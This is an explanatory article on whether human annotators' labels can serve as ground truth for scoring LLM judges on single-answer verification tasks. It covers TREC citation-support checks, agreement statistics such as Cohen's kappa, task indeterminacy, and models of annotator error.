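# Human Labels as Ground Truth for Language Models on Tasks with One Correct Answer

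## How is a human's answer used to score a language model?

Large language models (LLMs) are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text and write text in reply to a request. People know them mostly as chatbots, but researchers and companies also use them to label or grade items, such as marking a sentence as supported or unsupported by its source, or an exam answer as right or wrong. A model that does this in place of a person is called an LLM judge.

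To estimate how often a language model's labels are correct, evaluators usually have a person, the annotator, label the same items and count how often the model's label matches. The label the model has to match is called the reference label, and it becomes a gold label when evaluators treat it as correct. Treating it as correct seems least risky on a direct verification task, which asks whether an item meets a stated condition, such as "Does this passage support this sentence?" Evaluators often call such tasks objective and take the annotator's label as the truth.

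### One item from start to finish

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests search systems by giving many teams the same queries. In 2024, one track tested systems that look up web passages and write an answer with citations. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared human judgments with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o on whether a cited passage supports the sentence that cites it, in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*.

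The organisers first set the question and three permitted labels. "Full support" means the passage backs everything in the sentence, "partial support" means it backs only part of the sentence, and "no support" means it backs none of it. As a quick test, the instructions for GPT-4o also suggest putting "according to the citation" in front of the sentence and asking whether the result is accurate.

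One query concerned how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships. A sentence in a system's answer described her relationship with John Mayer as the inspiration for her song "Dear John", "reflecting her emotional turmoil". The cited passage, from a Business Insider timeline, recounts that a heartbroken Swift wrote the song about their break-up. A human judge read the sentence and the passage and chose "full support". GPT-4o received the same two texts and the three definitions and also returned "full support", without explanation, so the labels count as one match.

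The model's accuracy is the number of items on which its label matches the human's, divided by the total number of items. With 900 matches on 1,000 items, accuracy is 90%. All mismatches count equally, no matter how far apart the two labels are. If the human chose "full support", an answer of "partial support" lowers the model's accuracy as much as "no support" would.

### The truth, the human's answer and the model's answer

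The count compares the model's answer with the human's, but it doesn't compare either with the ground truth, the label that is correct given the passage and the definitions. For the "Dear John" sentence, all three are plausibly the same, although a strict reader might hesitate because the same passage reports that Swift refuses to admit the song is about Mayer.

The human judge and GPT-4o disagreed on another sentence from the same answer, which describes Swift as growing "less naive and more discerning in her romantic choices" as she matured. The cited passage quotes an unnamed source saying that she is now "way less naive" after a painful break-up. The human judge chose "no support" and GPT-4o chose "partial support". GPT-4o's label seems to fit the written definitions better, since the passage supports at least the part about naivety. But if the human label is the reference, GPT-4o's label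 is scored as a mistake. Scoring this way also counts a model's label as correct when the human and the model choose the same wrong label.

Published work often calls human labels "ground truth". Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues collected human labels "as a ground-truth assessment" for *Judging the Judges* (2024), and *FACTUM* (2026), a study of false citations, compares its LLM judge with "human ground truth". The related phrase "gold standard" came from medicine, where since about 1979 it has meant the reference test that researchers compare new tests against. That test is the best available under reasonable conditions, but it can be wrong.

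### Four kinds of check

Direct verification tasks differ in what the annotator compares the item with. In the TREC task, the annotator compares it with a supplied passage and so has everything needed to answer. *FACTUM* used the same kind of check, restricting its judge to narrow questions about whether a source attests a claim.

An annotator who labels a claim about the world has to find the evidence, because the item includes no passage. For example, to label the sentence "Sachin Tendulkar was the first cricketer to score 10,000 Test runs," the annotator must find a record of Test cricket and decide whether to trust it. The sentence is false, because Sunil Gavaskar reached 10,000 first. A wrong label can come from a poor search as easily as from careless reading.

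Checking a model's answer is much easier with an answer key, the set of reference answers published with a test. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues gave nine models 400 questions from the quiz collection TriviaQA, and people marked each response against the key. One question asked who first scored 10,000 runs in Test cricket, and the key listed Gavaskar's name in several spellings. An annotator who knows nothing about cricket can see that "Sachin Tendulkar" is not on the list. Annotators still have to judge whether a response means the same as a reference answer, and the guidelines settle the common cases in advance. If the key has "December 20", then "December" is incorrect, but "December 20, in Paris" is correct as long as the extra detail is not wrong. The annotators assume the key is correct, so a mistake in it would pass into every label that depends on it.

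The last kind of check is whether a text has some feature. In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) used LLM judges to record whether chatbot responses generalise about a group of people, express empathy, or validate the user's feelings. Here the annotator needs only the text and a definition. Pawar and colleagues suspect that a stock courtesy such as "I would be happy to try to help you" may be enough for a judge to find a humanlike trait. It is easy to check whether a response contains the word "happy", but whether it expresses emotion depends on how someone has defined that, which raises the question of whether the task is objective.

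### Answering the question or marking an answer

A human can supply the reference in two ways. In the first, an independent annotator sees the item and the rules and chooses a label. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, one author labelled 504 responses by written rules. The author did not see the verdicts of the two LLM judges under test or know which model configuration had produced each response.

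The alternative is to show the annotator the model's label and ask whether it is right. Pawar and colleagues gave two annotators spreadsheets with the original post, the response, the judge's label and a drop-down menu with the choices "correct" and "incorrect". This is quick but yields less information. If the task has three labels, an answer of "incorrect" doesn't show which of the other two is right. Seeing the model's label may also affect the annotator's verdict. The TREC study used both methods, on separate sets of queries. Some judges worked from scratch, and others saw GPT-4o's label beside the passage.

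In the TriviaQA exercise, annotators decided for themselves whether each model response matched the key, and the researchers then compared their verdicts with those of thirteen separate judge models. This differs from the second method, even though people marked a model's output as correct or incorrect, because that output was the item under examination.

What a reported agreement figure means depends on how the labels were made. With independent labels, 90% agreement means that two separate readings of the evidence gave the same answer 90% of the time. With marked labels, it means that a person who had already seen the answer accepted it 90% of the time.

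### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It is calculated the same way as accuracy, but without assuming that one of the two sets of labels is correct.

Both figures can look good for a poor reason. If nearly every item belongs to one class, two annotators who pay little attention will still agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

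kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o, the observed agreement, is the share of items that got the same label from both annotators. The chance agreement, p_e, is the share that would match if each annotator handed out labels at random in their usual proportions. p_e is the sum, over all labels, of the share of items to which the first annotator gave that label multiplied by the share to which the second did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

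Suppose two annotators check 100 statements against their sources. Both say "supported" on 85 and "not supported" on 5. They disagree on the remaining 10, with each annotator saying "supported" on 5 of them.

| | B: supported | B: not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: supported** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| **A: not supported** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Observed agreement is (85 + 5) / 100 = 0.90. Each annotator says "supported" 90% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

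At least one annotator doubted 15 of the statements in the table, and the annotators agreed on only 5 of those. These 15 matter most if the goal is to catch unsupported statements. An annotator who said "supported" every time without reading anything would also agree with A on 90 statements, but kappa would be 0. If the classes had been balanced, with 45 joint verdicts of each kind and the same even split on the other 10, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

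Real data can be more lopsided than this. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared the stages at which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models failed at recommending products. The two sets of results agreed on 95.1% of cases, but more than 96% of the failures in each set fell in the first stage, so chance agreement was 93.0% and kappa was only 0.29.

Even so, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports that researchers who validate LLM judges still rely mostly on raw agreement. In the TriviaQA results, some judge models agreed with the human on more than 90% of individual answers but still gave a model an overall score more than 10 points away from the human's. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues found Scott's pi more informative. It is closely related to kappa and has the same value when each annotator uses each label as often as the other does,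 as in the table above.

When a class is rare, a handful of disagreements can lower kappa sharply, so Pawar and colleagues dropped it and reported accuracy for each label instead. It is probably safest to publish the full table of counts, so that readers can calculate any of these measures. However, none of them uses the ground truth. If B in the table were a model and A the human reference, the same 90 matches would be reported as 90% accuracy, whether or not A was right.

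### A small human sample, then the model alone

Human labels are the reference, but people label only some of the responses because labelling them all would take too much work. Pawar and colleagues collected about 1.1 million chatbot responses, and their judges produced about 16 million labels. At thirty seconds a label, one person would need more than sixty years of full-time work to produce that many. The two human annotators made 4,500 judgements between them.

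In the usual compromise, described in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026), experts label a small sample, and the LLM judge labels the rest alone if its agreement with the experts passes some threshold. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, treats agreement with human annotators as central to validating a judge and found a median kappa of 0.78 across ten studies. For *FACTUM*, two people checked 100 judgements. The judge's average kappa with them was 0.68, close to the 0.71 between the two people.

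Some studies then rely heavily on the result. *PRAGREST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a model's own verdicts on whether an answer was correct to select training examples and to reward the model during further training. Those verdicts matched the human consensus on 80% of the 100 examples that people reviewed. Sampling error alone gives that figure a margin of about eight points either way.

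Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) used a larger sample in *Knowing Before Saying*. Paid master's students marked 1,000 solutions to maths problems from each of three collections against reference answers, and GPT-4o mini's labels matched theirs for 90.9% to 94.8% of the solutions. Llama 3.1 8B generated all of these solutions. For a second model, Mistral 7B, GPT-4o mini supplied every label, including those in the test set, and Afzal and colleagues advise caution with those results.

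The compromise is sound if the sample resembles the rest of the data, is large enough, and has correct human labels. Kim's criticisms concern the first two conditions, since researchers often label whichever items are convenient and seldom justify how many they label. Agreement can also vary widely within one project. In a study of empathic communication that Kim cites, weighted kappa between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects. Kim recommends drawing the human sample at random and using its labels in the final estimate to correct for the judge's errors. If the judge predicts human ratings fairly well, 65 human reviews combined with 2,000 automatic ones can give an estimate as precise as one from 200 human reviews alone.

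The third condition is harder to meet through design, because the correction treats the human labels as the standard. Kim starts from that assumption. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents software that makes a similar correction and can work even when the judge is biased, but it too needs good human labels. If the annotators misread the rules in the same way, the correction will move the judge's results towards that misreading.

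## What must be true for a task to count as objective?

Evaluators who treat a human label as the truth on a direct verification task usually rely on a short argument, though they seldom write it out:

1. Each item has one correct answer.
2. So if two annotators disagree, at least one of them has made a mistake.
3. So a careful annotator gives the correct answer, and that answer can stand for the truth.

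*Humans Hallucinate Too* (Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes steps 1 and 2 as the ordinary view of "objective" tasks, in which evaluators can define a correct answer and generally treat disagreement as error or noise. Step 2 follows from step 1, but step 3 doesn't follow from either, because an item may have one correct answer that the annotator has no way to find, and even careful people make mistakes.

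### Four claims in one argument

The argument that human labels are ground truth for tasks with one correct answer conflates four claims: that a fact makes an answer right or wrong, that the question as written has only one correct answer, that the annotator can find that answer, and that the annotator reports it correctly. Only the first two are features of the task, since the last two depend on the annotator.

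Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. No fact settles whether a joke is funny. The running time of a film is a fact, but "How long is it?" has two answers if the film has a theatrical and an extended edition. A tumour is either present or absent, but a radiologist may be unable to see it on the scan. Someone who has read a passage correctly may still click the wrong button.

Disagreement doesn't show which claim has failed. Suppose 100 annotators answer a yes/no question about one item, and 70 of them say "yes". Perhaps 70 people read the question one way and 30 read it another way. Perhaps all 100 would say "yes" on careful thought, but 30 were careless. Or perhaps all 100 find both answers reasonable, and 70 happen to pick "yes" because the form allows only one choice. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold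 Labels*, separate these three sources of variation in a formula for the labels on a single item:

O = F E θ*

Here θ* gives the share of annotators who, on careful thought, would endorse each possible set of answers: only "yes", only "no", or both. E gives the probability that carelessness turns one set into another, and F gives the probability of picking each single answer from a set. O is the split the evaluator sees, and many combinations of θ*, E and F produce the same O. A "maybe" option removes the uncertainty about F if annotators are instructed to choose it whenever both answers seem reasonable.

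The formula has no term for the truth. If every annotator carefully reaches the same wrong answer, θ* contains that answer as their considered view. The formula can therefore help an evaluator find out what annotators think, but not whether they are right.

### Objectivity and equanimity

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) uses two properties to decide how to score a model against people. A task has *objectivity* if each item has a correct answer, and *equanimity* if an error is equally bad on an obvious item and a borderline one. A missed tumour does a patient the same harm whether or not most radiologists would have spotted it, but the hospital may face more legal trouble for missing a tumour that 90% of radiologists would have caught than one that only 60% would have.

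The two properties lead to a decision tree, which this table sets out:

| Does each item have a correct answer? | Do all errors cost the same? | Can evaluators obtain the correct answers? | How to score the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Not applicable | Against each annotator separately, then average the scores |
| Yes | No | Either | Against each annotator separately, then average the scores |
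| Yes | Yes | Yes | Against the correct answers |
| Yes | Yes | No | No method has a theoretical justification |

Evaluators usually score a model against the majority vote of several annotators rather than against one annotator at a time, hoping to cancel out individual quirks. But a majority vote treats a 60–40 split as if it were unanimous. Suppose that 60% of people would say that each comment in a collection violates a website's rules, and that a model flags every comment. The model agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. Against the majority vote of three people it scores about 65%, and as the panel grows its score approaches 100%. If there is no correct label independent of people's judgements, 60% is the right figure, because that is how often the model agrees with an individual person.

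Scoring against a majority vote can rank two models in the wrong order. If four of ten comments offend 90% of people and the other six offend 40%, a model that flags all ten agrees with individual people 60% of the time on average, and a model that flags none agrees 40% of the time. The majority of a very large panel would label only the first four offensive, so against its vote the first model scores 40% and the second 60%. Having several annotators is still useful, because averaging a model's scores against each of them gives a steadier estimate than a score against one person.

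Resnick and colleagues recommend the same method when a correct answer exists but obvious errors are more serious. The method penalizes a model more for missing an item that 90% of annotators would flag than for missing one that 60% would flag. They recommend this weighting over other possible ones because evaluators can calculate it directly from the labels they have.

Whether equanimity holds for a support check depends on the purpose. An auditor who wants to know what share of a system's citations fail cares equally about every failure, while a company worried about embarrassment cares more about the glaring ones. Plain accuracy counts all errors equally, so an evaluator who reports it on an objective task has assumed both properties. If the evaluator has only human labels to score against, the evaluation belongs in the bottom row of the table. Resnick and colleagues consider that combination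 uncommon, and it may be across labelling as a whole, but it fits the usual way of scoring direct verification tasks fairly well.

A task is objective in this sense only if there is a fact to report and the question identifies it, and the task's designers have some control over the question. For example, a platform can treat its moderation policy as giving every post a correct label, so that disagreement over whether a post is "dehumanizing" only means the post is hard to judge. Or it can treat the policy as general guidance, so that a post is more dehumanizing if 90% of annotators say it is than if 60% do. Resnick and colleagues think a reasonable analyst could take either view.

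### Ambiguity and vagueness

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two reasons a question can lack a single correct answer. An ambiguous question gives too little information to identify one reading, while a vague question doesn't make clear where the boundary between possible answers lies.

Their example asks whether the statement "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory toward a person or group. An American may take "Cheesehead" as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team and answer "no". A Dutch annotator may know it as a slur from the Second World War and answer "yes". Naming the speaker's country would probably remove this ambiguity. The word "derogatory" is also vague, since people who agree on what the speaker meant may still disagree about whether a mild joke counts as derogatory.

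Either problem can make a task *indeterminate*, which means that some items have more than one correct response. The *valid response set* of an item contains every answer that is correct under at least one reasonable reading. For the "Cheesehead" item it contains both "yes" and "no". In this notation, ordinary accuracy is

M = P(model's answer = human label)

and Guerdan and colleagues define its true performance as

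M* = P(model's answer is in the valid response set).

If the human chose "no" for "Cheesehead" and the model chose "yes", the disagreement counts as an error under M but not under M*. In a simulation, M underestimated M*, and the gap grew with the share of indeterminate items.

Working out the valid response set for every item would take a lot of work, so Guerdan and colleagues propose two ways to bound M* with less information. The *prevalence bound* requires only an estimate of how many items are indeterminate, while the *partition bound* requires knowing which ones they are. Suppose a model chooses among three labels for 1,000 items and matches the human on 800, and assume that the human label is always valid. If we estimate from a random sample that 10% of the items are indeterminate, then up to 100 of the model's 200 mismatches may be valid answers, and M* lies between 80% and 90%. Now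 suppose reviewers identify the 100 indeterminate items and find that the model mismatched on 40 of them. The other 160 mismatches are certainly errors, so M* lies between 80% and 84%.

One shortcut for finding the indeterminate items is to pick those with low agreement among annotators. This is risky for checks with a factual answer, because annotators may disagree even when only one answer is correct. For example, radiologists may disagree about a faint tumour, and a model that missed it would then not be marked wrong. By design, the measure also gives full marks to a random guess on a yes/no item where both answers are valid.

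In a direct verification task, it is often better to fix an ambiguous question. Guerdan and colleagues point out that evaluators can't simply drop ambiguous items from tests of harm and safety, because many people regard those tasks as inherently subjective. Someone who checks citations has more freedom to define exactly what counts as a correct answer.

### Does the passage support the sentence?

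This question seems to leave room for opinion mainly when the passage supports most of the sentence but not all of it. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) gives a real case from the year after the Taylor Swift example. In an answer about sport and society, a system wrote a sentence claiming that milestones like Jackie Robinson's breaking of racial barriers still matter today, but that racial inequality and representation "remain critical concerns". The cited web page, an outline of topics in modern sport, lists Robinson's entrance into baseball as perhaps the most famous case of integration and refers to soccer's struggle with racism "to this day". The published excerpt contains nothing about representation.

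Two annotators could agree on all of this and still give opposite answers to a yes/no question. One says "yes" because the passage supports most of the sentence, and the other says "no" because it doesn't support all of it. They disagree because the question doesn't specify how much support is enough, not because either misread the passage.

A written rule removes that difference. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) told annotators to accept a text only if they could infer every part of it directly from the source. Even a slight change of detail made it "not fully attributable". Under this rule, the answer for the Robinson sentence is "no". The TREC organisers, who offered three labels, gave it "partial support". A looser rule that covered only the main point could make the answer "yes". Each rule leads to one answer, but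 the choice of rule affects the score of the system that wrote the sentence. TREC gives half credit for partial support, while the stricter rule gives none.

Smaller uncertainties remain under any of these rules. Under the formal definition that Rashkin and colleagues use, a sentence passes if a typical listener would affirm "According to the source, ..." followed by that sentence, "with a chosen level of confidence", and somebody has to choose that level. In one of their invented examples, the source gives the running times of the theatrical editions of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the sentence puts the full *Lord of the Rings* trilogy at 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the annotator has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that the sentence refers to the theatrical editions.

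More rules can settle such cases one at a time. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators collect items they found hard to judge, decided those items themselves, and added the recurring patterns to the guidelines. They also had five people judge every example. The TREC definitions could use a similar rule for passages that are on topic but back no part of the sentence. None of the three labels quite fits these passages, because "No support" describes a passage that is "completely irrelevant".

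Much of the disagreement on checks of this kind is about whether there is enough evidence to judge the claim. In *AmbiFC* (2021), a project on fact-checking ambiguous claims, annotators judged whether sections of Wikipedia articles supported a claim, refuted it, or were neutral. They agreed completely on 63,201 sections. They split between "supported" and "neutral" on 20,366, between "refuted" and "neutral" on 10,778, and between "supported" and "refuted" on only 6,248. About five in six of these splits were therefore about whether the section gave enough evidence, rather than whether that evidence supported or refuted the claim. The vagueness of "enough" is a likely cause, but an annotator who overlooks the key sentence will also answer "neutral".

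### A precise rule for the wrong question

A rule can give every item exactly one answer and still produce useless labels. Guerdan and colleagues imagine guidelines under which a comment counts as derogatory if it contains a word from a fixed list. Every comment then has one correct label, and a simple program could assign it. If the list is poor, though, high accuracy on this task is almost no evidence that a model can recognise derogatory comments.

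Something similar seems to have happened in a study of television violence that Kraus and Kroll (2025) describe as a warning in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*. The researchers focused so much on getting their annotators to agree that they ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would accept that result, however consistently the annotators applied the scheme.

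Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) go further in *Position* and argue that every ground truth is a human construction. One of their examples is a catalogue of craters on Mars. Its makers counted a crater as "fresh" only if they had images of the site from both before and after the impact, so they probably labelled some recent craters "not fresh" because they had no earlier image. Another example is a well-known mushroom dataset with labels from a field guide. The compilers put species of "unknown edibility" in the poisonous class, and no record remains of which species those were.

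These cases show that people choose the question and can choose badly, but a question can still have a correct answer once it is chosen. Whether images exist from before and after an impact is a matter of fact. The mushroom labels may all be correct as answers to "Did the guide's experts know this species to be edible?", while some are wrong as answers to "Is this species poisonous?" The mistake is to treat answers to the first question as answers to the second. Högberg and colleagues are right to ask dataset makers to document such decisions, because a later user can't detect the mismatch from the labels alone.

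### Disagreement as information

Another objection is that rules hide useful information. Aroyo and Welty (2015) report in *Truth Is a Lie* that more precise guidelines remove disagreement without improving the labels, because they force annotators into choices they may not believe. One set of guidelines told annotators to assume that geographic relations never change. Under that rule, a sentence in which Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos" in the nation's capital counts as locating her in the capital, although an ordinary reader would probably conclude that she had left.

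Aroyo and Welty hold that, outside mathematics, truth is relative and depends mostly on agreement. Their evidence comes from a task in which annotators named the relation between two terms in medical sentences. All the annotators chose "treats" for a sentence that described antibiotics as the first treatment for typhus. They split on a sentence that said people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were in short supply during the Second World War. A close reader can infer from this second sentence that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence doesn't clearly express it. A single gold label for each sentence would hide the difference between the clear case and the doubtful one.

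A third sentence describes a physician as the first to identify the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease that haemophiliacs develop. Medical experts marked a causal relation because they knew one existed, while lay annotators kept to the wording and marked none. The disagreement exposes an ambiguity in the task, because the experts judged whether the relation was true and the lay annotators judged whether the sentence expressed it. An annotator checking whether a cited passage supports a claim could make the same mistake as the experts by relying on what they already know about the subject.

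Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether such differences would disappear with more annotators. They showed each of about 500 pairs of sentences to 50 people, who used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was to be true given the first. For 20% of the pairs, the ratings contained a substantial second cluster, so no single answer described them well. People differed, for example, over whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. In a further experiment, ratings varied more as people saw more context, from single words to whole sentences to a full paragraph, although longer texts are also more tiring to judge.

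This is strong evidence that people draw different conclusions from ordinary language and that some of the differences are stable, but it is weaker evidence about direct verification. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski kept the instructions light because they wanted to study the inferences people make naturally. Even so, most pairs showed consensus around one answer. A support check with a written rule about inference and background knowledge is a different task, so the 20% figure may not apply to it.

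In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) uses "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators and keeps "error" for mistakes such as slips of attention. If one person asks "Everything ok?" and the other replies "I'm just mad at my agent", annotators can reasonably differ over whether the reply means yes or no. Plank argues that evaluators who force a single label on such items may be steering models toward the wrong goal, and asks dataset makers to publish each annotator's labels. Publishing these labels would also help with factual checks, because others could use them to look for unclear questions.

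*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, is the most sweeping recent version of this view. It rejects the search for a single right answer and argues that statistical methods wrongly treat differences in viewpoint as error. Many of its examples concern questions such as what counts as hate speech or whether a public place feels safe. Women and men may answer the safety question differently because they face different risks, and then no single fact about the place makes either answer wrong. The argument is convincing for those tasks, but it gives little reason to think that two people who get different word counts for the same document are both right.

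### When a different answer is simply wrong

Plank accepts that a single truth makes sense for questions such as "Does this image contain a bird?" and "What is the capital of Italy?", on which people largely agree. Kraus and Kroll adapt a fuller classification from earlier work on content analysis. *Manifest content* is observable on the surface, such as the number of times the name "Susan" appears in a document. It has one correct answer, and anyone who reports a different number has probably made a mistake. With *latent pattern content*, people can still reasonably disagree to some extent under good guidelines, as when an image is unclear. Judgments of *latent projective content*, such as whether language is sexist, depend on personal beliefs and experience. Kraus and Kroll would treat disagreement as mere noise only for manifest content, though they warn that labels for the other kinds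 also contain careless errors.

Some support checks probably involve manifest content, and others latent pattern content. Comparing a date in a sentence with a date in the passage is close to counting names. Deciding whether racism in soccer is enough to show that racial inequality remains a "critical concern" in sport takes more interpretation. Support checks within the same dataset could therefore differ in whether they are objective.

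Disagreement alone doesn't show that several answers are correct. Radiologists may split 60–40 over a scan, and a biopsy may later show that the majority was wrong. If truth were only consensus, it would be hard to explain why the biopsy should outweigh the vote. In practice, Aroyo and Welty don't accept every label. They classify a worker as low quality if the worker consistently disagrees with the crowd and doesn't generally agree with any other individual worker.

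Chochlakis and colleagues consider a label reasonable if a person who would have chosen differently can still accept some line of reasoning that leads to it. They designed this test for tasks about emotion and morality, but it also works for support checks. Without a rule about partial support, "yes" is a reasonable answer for the Jackie Robinson sentence, because someone who answers "no" can still see that the passage backs most of it. Once the evaluator adds the rule that the passage must back every part, "yes" is an error unless its defender can point to words in the passage about representation.

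## Does agreement between annotators show that a task is objective?

Agreement between annotators is not a reliable sign of whether a task is objective, although studies often treat it as one. As in the earlier example of a 70–30 split, annotators may disagree because they were careless or the question was unclear, rather than because their views really differ. Hard items can also cause disagreement. High agreement may mean that the annotators found the correct answer, but they may also have made the same mistake, or one label may be so common that high agreement is likely even by chance.

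van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, give examples of both problems. They made small edits to stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, to see whether the edits changed language models' verdicts. Two reviewers then checked 100 edited stories. Both said that the moral conflict was intact in all 100, so they agreed perfectly, but kappa is undefined because chance agreement is also 100%. When asked whether each edit had changed the feature it was meant to change, one reviewer said yes 100 times and the other 98 times. Agreement was 98% and kappa was 0. Most of the edits probably worked, but these figures don't show that either reviewer would have noticed a failed one.

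The reviewers also looked for unintended changes. One flagged 19 of the 100 stories, the other flagged 8, and they agreed on 75, which means that only one story was flagged by both. This is close to a factual check, since anyone can compare two versions of a story and see what changed, yet kappa was slightly below zero. The reviewers may have overlooked changes or disagreed about how large a change had to be before it counted.

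### The four parts of a label

To separate these causes, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a model that survey researchers use for errors in people's answers:

observed label = true label + item difficulty + stable annotator tendency + momentary noise

In symbols, the label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t is

Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

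Labels such as "true" and "false" can't be added to numbers, so in the statistical version the terms add up to a score that determines how likely the annotator is to give the correct label. Each term multiplies the odds of a correct label. For example, an annotator who is right on 95% of ordinary items has odds of 19 to 1. If an item is hard enough to divide those odds by nine, they drop to about 2 to 1, and the annotator is right only 68% of the time.

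Chew and colleagues illustrate the terms with two imaginary annotators who each label the same claims twice as true, false or unverifiable. For "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth," one answers "true" both times and the other answers "true" and then "false", a change that is momentary noise, perhaps from tiredness. For a true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures, an annotator with medical knowledge answers "true" twice and the other answers "false" twice, which shows a stable difference between them.

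The example of item difficulty is the false claim that a recent study proves coffee cures depression. The caption says both annotators make the same mistake, but the illustration shows one answering "unverifiable" twice and the other correctly answering "false" twice, the same pattern as for vitamin D. Two annotators and one claim are not enough to tell a hard item from a weak annotator. If most of a large panel got the coffee claim wrong, the likely cause would be the claim, whereas if one person got most medical claims wrong, the likely cause would be that person. Measuring momentary noise requires the same people to label the same items again.

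Each of the three claims has one correct answer, but the annotators still disagree. If neither had any medical knowledge, both might wrongly label the vitamin D claim false, which would raise their agreement.

### A test for one shared truth

The model above assumes one true label for each item. Chew and colleagues also give a version in which annotators can have their own truths:

μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij

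The added term, δ_ij, is a stable difference in how annotator i interprets item j. For example, one annotator may consistently find "You're being ridiculous" offensive while another consistently does not.

Their test of which version fits a dataset looks at whether annotators accept one another's labels. They ran it on VariErr, a set of 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators judged whether the second sentence of each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote an explanation for each label. Two months later, the same four people reviewed all the labels and explanations without knowing who had written them. They accepted about 90%. The test splits the variation in acceptance into four sources:

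| Source of variation | Variance | What a large value would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.94 | Some items attract doubtful labels, whoever writes or reviews them |
| Reviewer | 1.16 | Some people are stricter reviewers than others |
| Author of the label | 0.02 | Some people's labels are less acceptable to everyone |
| Pairing of author and reviewer | 0.23 | Some people accept particular colleagues' labels unusually often or seldom |

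A dataset behaves as if it had one shared truth if the item variance is much larger than the other three, and as if it had individual truths if the author and pairing variances are much larger than the item variance. VariErr fits neither description. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe it better, mainly because the pairings matter and reviewers differ. But the item variance is four times the pairing variance, and the people who wrote the labels hardly differ. The largest source of variance is the reviewer, and two reviewers can believe in the same truth while one is stricter about accepting an explanation.

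The test also involved only four people. Their 16 pairings include each person reviewing their own labels, and people may accept their own reasoning more readily than others', which would raise the pairing variance. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two annotators may agree because they use the same shortcut or learned from the same examples, so they treat the pattern as evidence rather than proof of individual truths.

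Whether errors vary more between items or between annotators also depends on the definition of an error. If an error is a departure from the consensus label, items differ more than annotators do, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30. If an error is a label that the annotator who gave it later rejected, the standard deviation is only 0.05 for items and 1.19 for annotators. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a departure from consensus, but lower odds of an annotator rejecting their own label. The ninefold figure is partly a result of the method, because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous items from the pattern of annotations.

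Even a clear result in favour of a shared truth would not show that the labels are correct. Items can differ in matters of taste too, since nearly everyone finds some jokes funny but people disagree about others. And if all four annotators make the same mistake on an item, the consensus version counts all four labels as correct. The test is more useful for deciding what to repair. Chew and colleagues recommend clarifying the items and instructions when most of the variation comes from items, and keeping each person's labels when most of it comes from stable differences between people.

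### Narrow checks and judgments of quality

In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, two people read the reasoning that language models wrote before giving a verdict. They recorded whether the model tried to check its conclusion and whether that attempt was strong or weak. They agreed more on whether there was an attempt (kappa 0.90) than on its quality (kappa 0.77), as we would expect if agreement tracked objectivity.

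An LLM judge also agreed with the human labels more on presence than on quality. Its kappa with them was 0.65 for presence and 0.58 for quality in the paper's appendix, although the main text gives 0.75 and 0.66. The appendix figures come from 99 and 74 pieces of reasoning, respectively. With samples that small, each kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.2, so a gap of 0.07 could easily be due to chance.

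Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Unjamming Deferrals*, tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams. Three raters scored its answers from 0 to 2 on groundedness, meaning whether the university's documents supported the answer, and on correctness, meaning whether the answer was accurate. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

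D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. But it also works for more than two raters and can count a disagreement between scores of 0 and 2 as larger than one between 1 and 2.

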